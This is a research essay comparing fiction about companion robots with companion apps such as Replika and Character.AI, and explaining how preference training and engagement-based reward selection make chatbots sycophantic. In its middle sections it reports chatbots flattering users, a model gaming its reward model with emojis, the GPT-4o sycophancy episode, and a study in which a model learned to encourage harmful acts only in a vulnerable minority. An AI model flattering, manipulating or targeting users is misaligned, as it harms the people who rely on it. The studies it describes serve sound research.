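# Fictional companions made to please, and how well they forecast companion apps

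## What is a made-to-please companion, and when does a story count as a forecast?

A made-to-please companion is an artificial being in fiction, such as a robot wife, a mechanical child or a voice in an earpiece, designed to be enjoyable company for its owner. A companion app is software sold for a continuing personal relationship with an artificial character, rather than for a task such as booking a train. Made-to-please companions have appeared in fiction for about two hundred years, or far longer if one counts Pygmalion's statue. The best-known apps, Replika and Character.AI, date from 2017 and 2022. People often say that some novel or film predicted these apps. Whether one did depends on how closely a story must match what the apps do to count as a forecast.

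In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), the student Nathanael reads his poems aloud to Olimpia, an automaton he believes is a professor's daughter. She answers "Ah, ah!", and he concludes that nobody has ever understood him so well. In December 2021, a nineteen-year-old Englishman, Jaswant Singh Chail, told the character he had created in Replika that he was an assassin. The character replied that it was impressed and that he was different from the others. Chail later entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and prosecutors read the messages to a London court in 2023.

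Both men got approval for whatever they said, but Nathanael had to supply the meaning of Olimpia's sighs himself, while the software produced a sentence fitted to what Chail had just written. Olimpia is an edge case for the definition because her makers did not build her for Nathanael. She belongs in this group because later fictional inventors deliberately try to produce the effect she has on him.

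### What the two apps offer

Replika belongs to Luka, a San Francisco company. According to eSafety's *Replika*, a guide entry by Australia's online safety regulator, the user designs a character by choosing its skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, then talks with it by text, voice message or call. The character can play a friend, a sibling, a mentor or a romantic partner. Its mood depends on what the user says, how often they get in touch, and how many gifts or coins they give it, which cost real money. Replika markets the companion as "Always on your side". Romance is a paid setting, and Replika lists it first among the features of its Pro subscription, ahead of unblurred selfies, background calls and a fully adjustable avatar. Replika advertises a higher tier, Ultra, as offering smarter replies, "elevated emotional intelligence and expression" and memories that the user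 can save.

Character.AI, made by the Californian company Character Technologies, offers many characters, whereas Replika offers one partner. Its store listing, *Character AI*, advertises millions of user-made characters, including heroes, villains and "loyal sidekicks", that people can text or call. Anyone can create a character by choosing a name, a picture and a description. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, explains that characters draw on recent chats and stay in role, and that users can pick facts for them to keep permanently. *Character Book*, an older company guide for creators, names four influences on a reply: the attributes the creator wrote, feedback such as users' star ratings, users' descriptions of themselves, and the conversation so far. Most of this is free, with advertisements. A subscription called c.ai+ gives faster replies. When gHacks' *character.ai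 Plus (c.ai+) explained* described it, it cost $9.99 a month and also let users skip the queue. Free users can spend tokens called Charms on an hour without advertisements. eSafety's *Character.AI* notes that users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended chats since 25 November 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that it had found a buyer by 3 December.

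Character.AI fits the definition less neatly than Replika does. The company calls itself an "entertainment platform" in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), but 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* found users turning to its chatbots for companionship and romance as well as for entertainment and role-play. Character.AI is therefore a companion app for some users and a storytelling game for others, and evidence about one group may not hold for the other.

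### The stories

Writers in several countries have tried the idea, in short stories and novels and later on screen.

| Year | Work | The companion |
|---|---|---|
| 1816 | E. T. A. Hoffmann, "The Sandman" | An automaton whose sighs a student takes for understanding |
| 1886 | Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, *The Future Eve* | An android that a fictional Thomas Edison builds for a disappointed lover |
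| 1895 | Alice W. Fuller, "A Wife Manufactured to Order" | A wife made to agree with her husband |
| 1938 | Lester del Rey, "Helen O'Loy" | A household robot that falls in love with one of the men who altered it |
| 1941 | Isaac Asimov, "Liar!" | A mind-reading robot that tells people what they wish to hear |
| 1951 | Isaac Asimov, "Satisfaction Guaranteed" | A robot servant on trial with an insecure housewife |
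| 1969 | Brian Aldiss, "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long" | An artificial boy who wants his mother's love |
| 1972 | Ira Levin, *The Stepford Wives* | Compliant robots that replace the wives of a suburb |
| 1981 | Tanith Lee, *The Silver Metal Lover* | A robot musician whose manufacturer recalls the model |
| 2001 | *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (film) | A robot child bound for good to the woman who activates his love |
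| 2010 | Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Digital creatures whose owners keep them after the seller closes |
| 2013 | "Be Right Back" (*Black Mirror*, television) | A copy of a dead man, built from his messages |
| 2013 | *Her* (film) | An operating system with which a lonely man falls in love |
| 2014 | *Ex Machina* (film) | A robot whose maker shaped her to attract one visitor |
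| 2016 | *Westworld* (television) | Robot hosts in a park where guests do as they like |
| 2017 | *Blade Runner 2049* (film) | A mass-market holographic girlfriend |
| 2021 | Kazuo Ishiguro, *Klara and the Sun* | An "Artificial Friend" bought for a sick girl |
| 2021 | *I'm Your Man* (film) | A robot built as one researcher's ideal partner |
| 2022 | *M3GAN* (film) | A doll that guards an orphaned girl, in the end by killing |
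| 2024 | Sierra Greer, *Annie Bot* | A robot girlfriend who adapts to her owner's moods |
| 2025 | *Companion* (film) | A robot girlfriend whose owner adjusts her by phone |

A few of these, "Liar!" among them, concern machines that their makers never meant as companions, but that please people all the same.

### Two kinds of match

A story can resemble later events in two ways. In a theme match, the story shows a feeling or situation that later occurred, but not what caused it. In a mechanism match, the story also shows the cause.

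Suppose a 1950 magazine story describes a widower who rents a mechanical housekeeper. She praises his cooking and his opinions, he stops seeing his friends, and when she goes away for repair he cannot sleep. In one version, she praises him because her inventor gave her a loving heart. In another, the rental firm charges by the hour, a meter in her chest records which remarks keep the customer in the room, and each spring the firm builds the most successful remarks into all its housekeepers. Now suppose that seventy years later people grow attached to chatbots whose makers adjust them using similar records of what keeps users talking. The first version is a theme match, because it includes the attachment but not its commercial cause, and the second is a mechanism match. If the firm had charged by the hour without measuring anything, the story would count as a forecast of the motive only.

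The distinction matters in practice because a reader who wanted to spare the next widower would have worried about inventors' motives after reading the first version, but would have asked to see the rental contract and the meter after reading the second.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a story was a forecast, because anyone who knows the outcome can stretch an old text to fit it. In an essay on the record of well-known futurists, the programmer Dan Luu notes that admirers of the architect Buckminster Fuller credit him with predicting Bitcoin. Fuller once spoke in an interview of a future accounting system in which wealth is really energy, and Bitcoin takes energy to produce. Luu went back to the interview and found that Bitcoin does not come close to the system Fuller described. Readers who know about Replika can make the same mistake with any story about an obliging robot.

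Choosing examples selectively adds to the error. If twenty stories each imply five things about the future and ten of the hundred come true, an article that mentions only those ten makes a ten per cent success rate look perfect. Anyone who lists companion stories in 2026 already knows which products exist and will tend to remember the stories that resemble them. The remedy is to count the misses too, including developments that no story had shown. For example, the Big Issue recounts that Asimov published a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done it.

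### Does fiction predict at all?

Ursula K. Le Guin thought it was a mistake to read science fiction as a forecast. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote in *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness* (Le Guin, 1976), a preface added to a later edition of her 1969 novel about a planet of androgynous people. She begins with extrapolation, in which a writer takes a present trend, purifies it and extends it into the future. She compares this to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people. The mice nearly always get cancer, and strictly extrapolative fiction nearly always ends in the loss of liberty or of life on Earth. She grants that extrapolation is one element of science fiction but denies that it is the point. Her own book is a thought-experiment, a "let's say" that allows her to describe people as they already are. She does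 not mean her androgynes as a prediction of what humans will become, and she regards the future in fiction as a metaphor.

On Le Guin's view, grading Hoffmann's Olimpia against Replika treats a description of people as a prediction. Her objection has force as an account of what writers intend. But a true description of people can stay true, and a story that was right about vanity in 1816 will look prophetic whenever somebody finds a new way to serve vanity. So if Le Guin's argument holds, we should expect many theme matches and not be impressed by them. Mechanism matches would be harder to explain away, because the causes in question (a subscription, a training method) did not exist for Hoffmann to describe. Her example of the mice also suggests that a story's catastrophic ending is poor evidence of how often ordinary users come to harm, because the ending results from the size of the dose.

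Some science-fiction writers also made predictions outside their fiction, and Arb Research, a small research firm, has scored those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for the work and chose these three because they were famous for entertaining people, not for being right. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find by pattern-matching and by hand. Scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and recorded how far ahead it looked and whether it concerned technology alone or its effect on the economy or culture. They also graded difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that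 no existing trend suggested.

The results below cover predictions for at least thirty years ahead. The hit rates exclude ambiguous cases, and the last column shows the totals minus the technology predictions.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, all | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
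| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on a telephone screen. He also expected ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. On predictions graded 4 or 5 for difficulty, Clarke scored 58 per cent, Asimov 48 and Heinlein 6. Leech (2022), in the project's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the three neither great nor terrible. The last column matters most for companion apps, though it rests on few predictions for Asimov and Heinlein. All three writers were worse at predicting what people and markets would do with machines than what the machines could do, and a forecast about companionship is mostly about what people and markets will do.

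Luu judges futurists in general much more harshly, scoring the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. The gap comes partly from the choice of people and partly from how their predictions were marked. Kurzweil's admirers cite a list of his predictions as 86 per cent correct, and Luu scored the same list at 7 per cent. Since scorers can disagree that much over plain statements in nonfiction, anyone scoring novels needs to set the marking rule before checking which predictions came true.

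Arb never used fiction as a source, and its hit rates do not carry over to plots. An essayist who writes that something will happen by 2014 makes a claim that readers can check, while a novelist makes no such claim and gives no date or probability for the plot. Novelists also need trouble for a plot, so they will seldom write about a companion that keeps its owner mildly content for ten years, however likely it may be in life. Arb's procedure does carry over, especially collecting failed predictions and grading predictions by difficulty. For example, the prediction that lonely people will enjoy flattery would earn a 1 on Arb's difficulty scale whenever it was made.

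Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's 2019 survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, shows how common the theme had become. It sorts what people have imagined about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a long life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, freedom from work with becoming redundant, and power over others with an uprising of the machines. The fourth pair is the hope that AI can fulfil one's desires (gratification) and the fear that humans will then become redundant to each other (alienation). Most stories about made-to-please companions fall somewhere between those two. Because the theme was so common, a writer who told another story about a lonely owner took little risk of being wrong. The list also doesn't specify what would make any of these hopes or fears come true.

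Cave and Dihal also argue that such imaginings can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate a technology, even when they have little to do with the real thing. Character.AI's *Character Book* opens with a promise to bring to life "the science-fiction dream of open-ended conversations". This influence makes any match, mechanism or theme harder to score, since a product may resemble a film because its makers had seen it.

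## How do companion apps learn to please their users?

Companion apps flatter their users partly because of the text they send to a language model with every message, and partly because of how developers train that model.

A language model assigns probabilities to text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the model uses them to write a reply. It takes the words so far, predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and repeats this until the reply is complete. This process favours a kind reply over a rude one only when the kind reply is more likely to follow the words so far.

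### From a language model to a character

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion app as a language model inside three layers: a definition of the persona, a store of memories and a set of human-like cues. The persona is text. Suppose a user has created a character called Mia and tells her that he has quit his job. The app sends the model a description of Mia (twenty-six, playful, fiercely loyal), followed by the recent conversation and his news. The model then produces a likely next line. A fiercely loyal friend would probably say well done, so Mia congratulates him, although nobody has trained the model to approve of resignations.

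Models don't reliably stay in character, so developers work on this separately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators gently provoked each character to see whether it would break its instructions, tagged the replies that did and rewrote some of them. The share of replies that broke the instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version of the model to 5.8 per cent in the eighth. If the instructions describe an adoring girlfriend, a model that follows them more closely will act adoring more consistently.

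To give Mia a memory, the app stores facts from earlier chats and inserts them into the same text, so that she can say she never liked his manager anyway. Character.AI extended this in 2026 with Lorebook, which, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, lets creators attach a world's history, places and backstories to a character. The conversation also influences style. When Meta's team removed all emojis from the text its scoring model saw, so that emojis could earn no reward, the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying earlier turns and exaggerating them.

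Rijo's examples of the human-like cues come from court papers that described Character.AI in December 2024. They include typing indicators, "um" and "uh", and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These cues make it easier to mistake Mia for a person, but they don't change her opinion of the resignation.

### Ratings and rewards

A model draws its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message in many ways. An app can generate several replies, score each with a reward model, and use the scores to choose the one it shows the user. The reward model is a second model that predicts how well people will rate a reply, or how long the reply will keep them talking.

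Many reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, rA and rB, and training adjusts these numbers to fit the raters' choices under the formula

P = 1/(1+exp(−(rA−rB)))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal rewards give a P of one half, and P approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

In preference training, developers use these rewards to change the language model itself. They look for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, which is a number b multiplied by a measure of how far the model has drifted from the original. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain. That requires r − b × log(new probability/original probability) to be the same for every reply to a given message, and rearranging gives

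new probability = original probability × exp(r/b), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

A small b lets the model move a long way in pursuit of reward, and a large b holds it near the original.

Suppose a user announces that his business plan can't fail. The original model agrees half the time and points out a flaw the other half. Raters prefer the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time. By the first formula, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With b = 0.1, the second formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds were even before training, so they become 7.4 to 1, and the raters' slight preference leads the trained model to agree 88 per cent of the time.

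The size of the jump depends on b and on the starting point. With b = 1 the model would agree 55 per cent of the time, matching the raters, and with b = 0.05 it would agree 98 per cent of the time. A model that originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time, because it assigned a very high probability to the plan being bad, would reach about 7 per cent at b = 0.1. If 55 per cent of raters had instead preferred the frank reply, agreement would have dropped from 50 to 12 per cent.

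Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in technical writing, increases agreement with a user's false belief when agreeable replies are over-represented among the replies that earn high rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so 88 per cent is the formula's result for an ideal case, not a measurement of any product.

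Choosing among candidate replies has a similar effect without any retraining. An app might generate four replies and show the one its reward model scores highest. If half of all replies are agreeable and the model always scores those above frank ones, the user sees a frank reply only when all four are frank, which happens one time in sixteen.

### What Chai measured

Chai Research, a small company whose app offers characters as friends, mentors or fictional figures, tested selection on its own customers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests. The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had further trained on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

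The team based its reward on users' behaviour instead of paying raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and as bad if the conversation ended. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user regenerated it, and a third used the star ratings the app requested for 5 per cent of replies. The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. For each message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

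Live tests compared users who got the selected replies with users who got the chatbot's first attempt. With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted whether the user would write back lengthened the average conversation by 51 per cent. One that predicted whether the user would ask for a new reply lengthened it by 21 per cent. Irvine and colleagues put the largest gain from any version at 70 per cent. Choosing from sixteen candidate replies instead of four added almost 14 per cent. The team stayed with four because of the computing cost and because a delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

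A separate test followed new users for thirty days, with a different reward model for each group.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if ten users in a hundred would otherwise have been active on the thirtieth day, the best method would have raised that to thirteen. The replies that made conversations longest differed from those that brought the most people back. "Engagement" therefore covers at least two targets, and a company has to decide which to pursue.

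Users gave the top star rating 84 per cent of the time, and a reward model that predicted top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Predicting ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by nearly 10 per cent, which suggests that avoiding replies people dislike matters more than finding ones they love.

The study is good evidence that selecting replies by reward keeps people talking. It is much weaker evidence about flattery, because Irvine and colleagues did not record whether the selected replies were more agreeable or whether users were better off after thirty days. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

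### Since 2023

GPT-J is now obsolete, but customers' behaviour is still used as a training signal. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes retraining frequently on recent conversations and using ratings to update the reward function. It presents this as a safety measure that keeps the system close to users' preferences. Chai now says on its website that it has twelve engineers and serves a million people a day, that its dataset contains over four billion messages, and that its models are "optimized for entertainment".

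Other developers have looked for better signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply, because hearts are common enough, clearly positive, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users return.

Nie and colleagues give the fullest recent account of engagement optimisation in such a product. Meta's team built fifteen versions of its model, the last eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, used it to train the chat model, and tested the new version on real users for seven days to see whether it was an improvement. Seven of the eight versions after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8 per cent rise in breadth, roughly how many days people used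 the characters, and a 19.4 per cent rise in depth, how much they used them if they used them at all.

The judgements behind these gains were noisy. Meta's reward models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60 per cent of the time, and 71 to 73 per cent of the time on pairs where three annotators agreed. Even weak preferences were enough to produce the gains, as one would expect from the formula.

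Version 12 of Meta's character model learned to score well without becoming more enjoyable to use. The reward model for user traffic rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but the replies had filled up with emojis and people used the characters slightly less intensively. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

The team also gave up training directly on predicted thumbs-ups. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, during the closing thanks and good wishes, so a model that learns from thumbs-ups learns to flatter. The team kept those predictions only to help choose which replies to include in the training data.

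### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already had that problem on a larger scale. ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion app, but 500 million people were using it each week when OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company realized something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

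OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gave the details. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

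An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.10 higher than an agreeable one on the main signal, but 0.30 lower on the thumbs signal. If b = 0.1 and the model starts out agreeing half the time, training on the main signal alone would reduce agreement to 27 per cent, while training on the sum of both signals would raise it to 88 per cent. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

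Some expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it had done well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one that does, and to let personality problems block a launch.

### Learning whom to flatter

The model in the worked example treats all users alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when users differ. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies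 more likely.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage users to give in. Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The original descriptions made the vulnerable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

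The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but a chatbot that had to book travel with a faulty tool then learned to talk people out of travelling, instead of lying that the booking had gone through. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users, because the tests include nobody who resembles those users.

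No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of their simulated reactions are unrealistic. They argue that the danger requires only a few users who reward harmful replies, which is hard to doubt. A real companion app that remembers months of conversation also has far better evidence of who is lonely or suggestible than the simulated therapist had from a short background description.

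### Has training reduced sycophancy?

Preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, and the 2026 evidence shows both effects. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X"), and generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of candidates. On the other questions, the same procedure made it less sycophantic. Overall, a fully trained version of the model was still more sycophantic than the version before preference training.

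*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that raters who pick the better of two replies can't convey the difference between a better reply and a more agreeable one, so no amount of preference data will remove sycophancy. That seems too strong. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured the correction on most questions, so comparisons evidently convey some of that difference.

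The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Across ten pairs of replies, raters might prefer the agreeable reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs, but prefer the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward depends on the average of the log-odds across pairs, so the one strong preference would outweigh the nine mild ones, and weak training would reduce agreement. The remedy they derive is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In earlier work, a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy, but it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and people often imply their beliefs without stating them.

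Companion apps are a harder case than factual questions, partly because there is often no correct answer to check a reply against. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. A paid annotator may not care whether Mia approves of a stranger's resignation, but the man who resigned does. Over Meta's fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. These changes are in the expected direction, but they do not measure sycophancy itself, since a cheerful reply can still disagree and a less preachy one is not necessarily flattering.

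### What is known about Replika and Character.AI

Neither of the best-known companies has published anything comparable to Chai's or Meta's accounts. Nie and colleagues call the methods of both "opaque".

Replika says on its help page that it combines its own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that the app formerly used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Luka had adapted, and that by early 2023 it had moved to a GPT-2 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said that staff had scripted most of the emotional dialogue in the early days, and that models now generated 80 to 90 per cent of it. She also said that Luka had considered limiting romantic conversations around 2018, but dropped the idea when users said that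 they helped with loneliness. In that case, user feedback shaped the app through a manager's decision rather than a reward model.

Character.AI built its own models from the start. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, its engineers adopted one design that saves computing power after finding that it "didn't hurt engagement significantly", so they were at least measuring engagement when they made technical decisions. AI Engineer says the company's Kaiju family of models was designed for engaging conversation. The company's own *Character Book* does not explain how users' star ratings affect a character's replies. The venture capital firm a16z wrote of a "magical data feedback loop" in which user engagement improves the underlying model, but it had invested in the company and was describing an opportunity rather than a training procedure.

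The claim that either company trained its models to keep users talking is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, since Chai had shown that the method works and both companies had the necessary data and a commercial motive. But Meta's team had the same data and motive, and found users' reactions too misleading to train on directly. Chai is a documented counterpart to the fictional firm that adjusts its companions according to how customers respond, while Replika is only a probable one.

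## Did fiction foresee flattery?

A sycophantic companion tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The real mechanism is training on users' ratings. Three stories written before computers could hold a conversation give other causes, though one comes close to this mechanism.

### Olimpia and Hadaly

In "The Sandman", Nathanael writes a poem about a sinister figure who destroys his happiness with his fiancée, Clara, and weeps as he reads it to her. Clara has found his recent work tedious but has kept quiet out of compassion. This time she holds him gently and tells him to throw the poem into the fire. He pushes her away and calls her an "inanimate, accursed automaton".

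In E.T.A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*, a student named Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton. He reads her poems, visions, romances and new sonnets every day, and decides that he has never had such a good listener. Hoffmann shows her talent for listening almost entirely through what she doesn't do. She doesn't knit, look out of the window, play with a lapdog or hide a yawn behind a cough. Apart from her sighs, she says only "Good night, dearest". Nathanael feels that her voice comes from inside himself, and the narrator agrees that it must, because she has never said anything else.

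Olimpia gives no opinion of Nathanael's poems, but she shows no signs of boredom, and he takes that for admiration. A companion app is never bored or busy either, so Hoffmann understood part of its appeal. But he didn't explain how a machine might come to say pleasing things, because Olimpia hardly speaks, so his story matches companion apps only in theme.

The android in Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *The Future Eve*, also translated as *Tomorrow's Eve*, speaks in whole sentences. According to Rutgers' *Tomorrow's Eve*, Villiers wrote a first version in 1878, amid the press excitement over Thomas Edison's new phonograph, and published the full novel in 1886. In the story, Lord Ewald is close to suicide because his beautiful fiancée has such a dull mind. A fictional Edison offers to build him a woman with her looks but without what Monoskop's *L'Ève future* calls her "bothersome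 personality". The android, Hadaly, speaks lines that Edison has recorded in advance. The recordings cannot respond to what Ewald says, so Edison relies on him to interpret them as answers to whatever is on his mind.

In *Conversation à Menlo Park, une lecture de L'Ève future*, Thorel (2025) reads this as a theory of poetry. In this theory, once no God guarantees what words mean, meaning moves into the silences between them and depends entirely on interpretation. Horoscopes similarly rely on interpretation for their meaning.

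Replika's early scripted dialogue somewhat resembled Hadaly's recordings, since many people will take a line that would comfort anybody as a reply meant for them. Villiers therefore partly predicted the mechanism of that version of the product, but not of software that composes a new sentence for each message. He may have doubted that recordings would be enough, since Imaginary Instruments notes that supernatural powers eventually give the android abilities she wasn't built with.

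### Herbie's lies

Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in May 1941, according to Telltale Books' *Liar!*, and Asimov (1950) reprinted it in *I, Robot*. In the story, an unexplained assembly-line fault lets a robot called Herbie read minds. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is thirty-eight and secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Calvin starts wearing lipstick after Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her and that the pretty visitor she remembers was only his cousin.

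The mathematician Peter Bogert wants to run the plant. Herbie tells him that the director, Alfred Lanning, has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Herbie also lets Bogert believe himself the better mathematician of the two, then does a calculation for Lanning that supports Lanning in a dispute with Bogert.

The lies last until Ashe tells Calvin that he is going to marry the visitor. When she confronts Herbie, he insists that she is dreaming. Lanning and Bogert then arrive together and ask whether Lanning has resigned, and Herbie cannot answer because either reply would hurt one of them. Calvin works out that Herbie has been lying to obey the First Law, which forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because Herbie reads minds, he can see that disappointment and wounded pride are injuries too, so he gives everyone the answer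 they want.

Calvin takes revenge by giving Herbie a dilemma. The two men want to know what went wrong in his assembly, but learning it from a machine would hurt them. She keeps telling him that he must tell them and that he mustn't, until he screams and collapses.

Herbie sometimes flatters people by disagreeing with them. When Calvin says that she is neither attractive nor young, he argues with her because she would like to be wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) widens the usual definition of sycophancy to cover cases like this, which it calls social sycophancy. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that he did what was right for him, the model has flattered him by contradicting what he wrote.

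### Herbie and preference training

Like a chatbot trained on ratings, Herbie says what will please the listener in the moment, without regard for how the listener will feel a week later. In both cases, the flattery can be a side effect. Asimov's engineers wanted a robot that wouldn't hurt anyone, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had looked beneficial.

Herbie differs greatly from a chatbot, though. His makers gave him an explicit rule, which he applies by reasoning about each listener. Preference training leaves no such rule in the model for an engineer to find and delete. Herbie can also read Ashe's mind, so he knows the truth, which he hides. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to walk out on his girlfriend has heard only his side, so it can mislead him without lying.

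Asimov's ending matches real chatbots least well. Opposite demands destroy Herbie, but a chatbot can tell Bogert in one conversation that he deserves the director's job and tell Lanning in another that nobody could replace him. Training on both men's ratings would not break it either. If the raters split evenly between the two answers, the model keeps giving each as often as before. If it can distinguish between the raters, it may learn to give each man the answer he likes, as the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do with a vulnerable minority of users.

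Readers of "Liar!" would have been right to ask what a machine's makers had told it to avoid, but they couldn't have relied on its contradictions to expose it. The story partly matches how companion apps come to flatter users, and it is the closest match of the three. Its robot has a goal that favors pleasing answers, but it doesn't learn from ratings, and no company gains when users come back.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

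In "Liar!" the damage comes from false facts, whereas the best-known experiments on AI sycophancy concern how people behave after a quarrel. Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science, took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts (Stanford, 2026). Her team's 2025 preprint reported two experiments with people, and the version published in *Science* under the same title included a third (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

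The researchers first measured how often eleven models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and another language model classified their replies.

| Prompts | Number | How often people endorsed the action | How often models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
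| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Their charts label each model with its difference from the human figure, so the 48 in the first row appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. The second row has a zero because the team chose only posts that Reddit users had condemned. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now well out of date, so the rates describe that generation and not today's.

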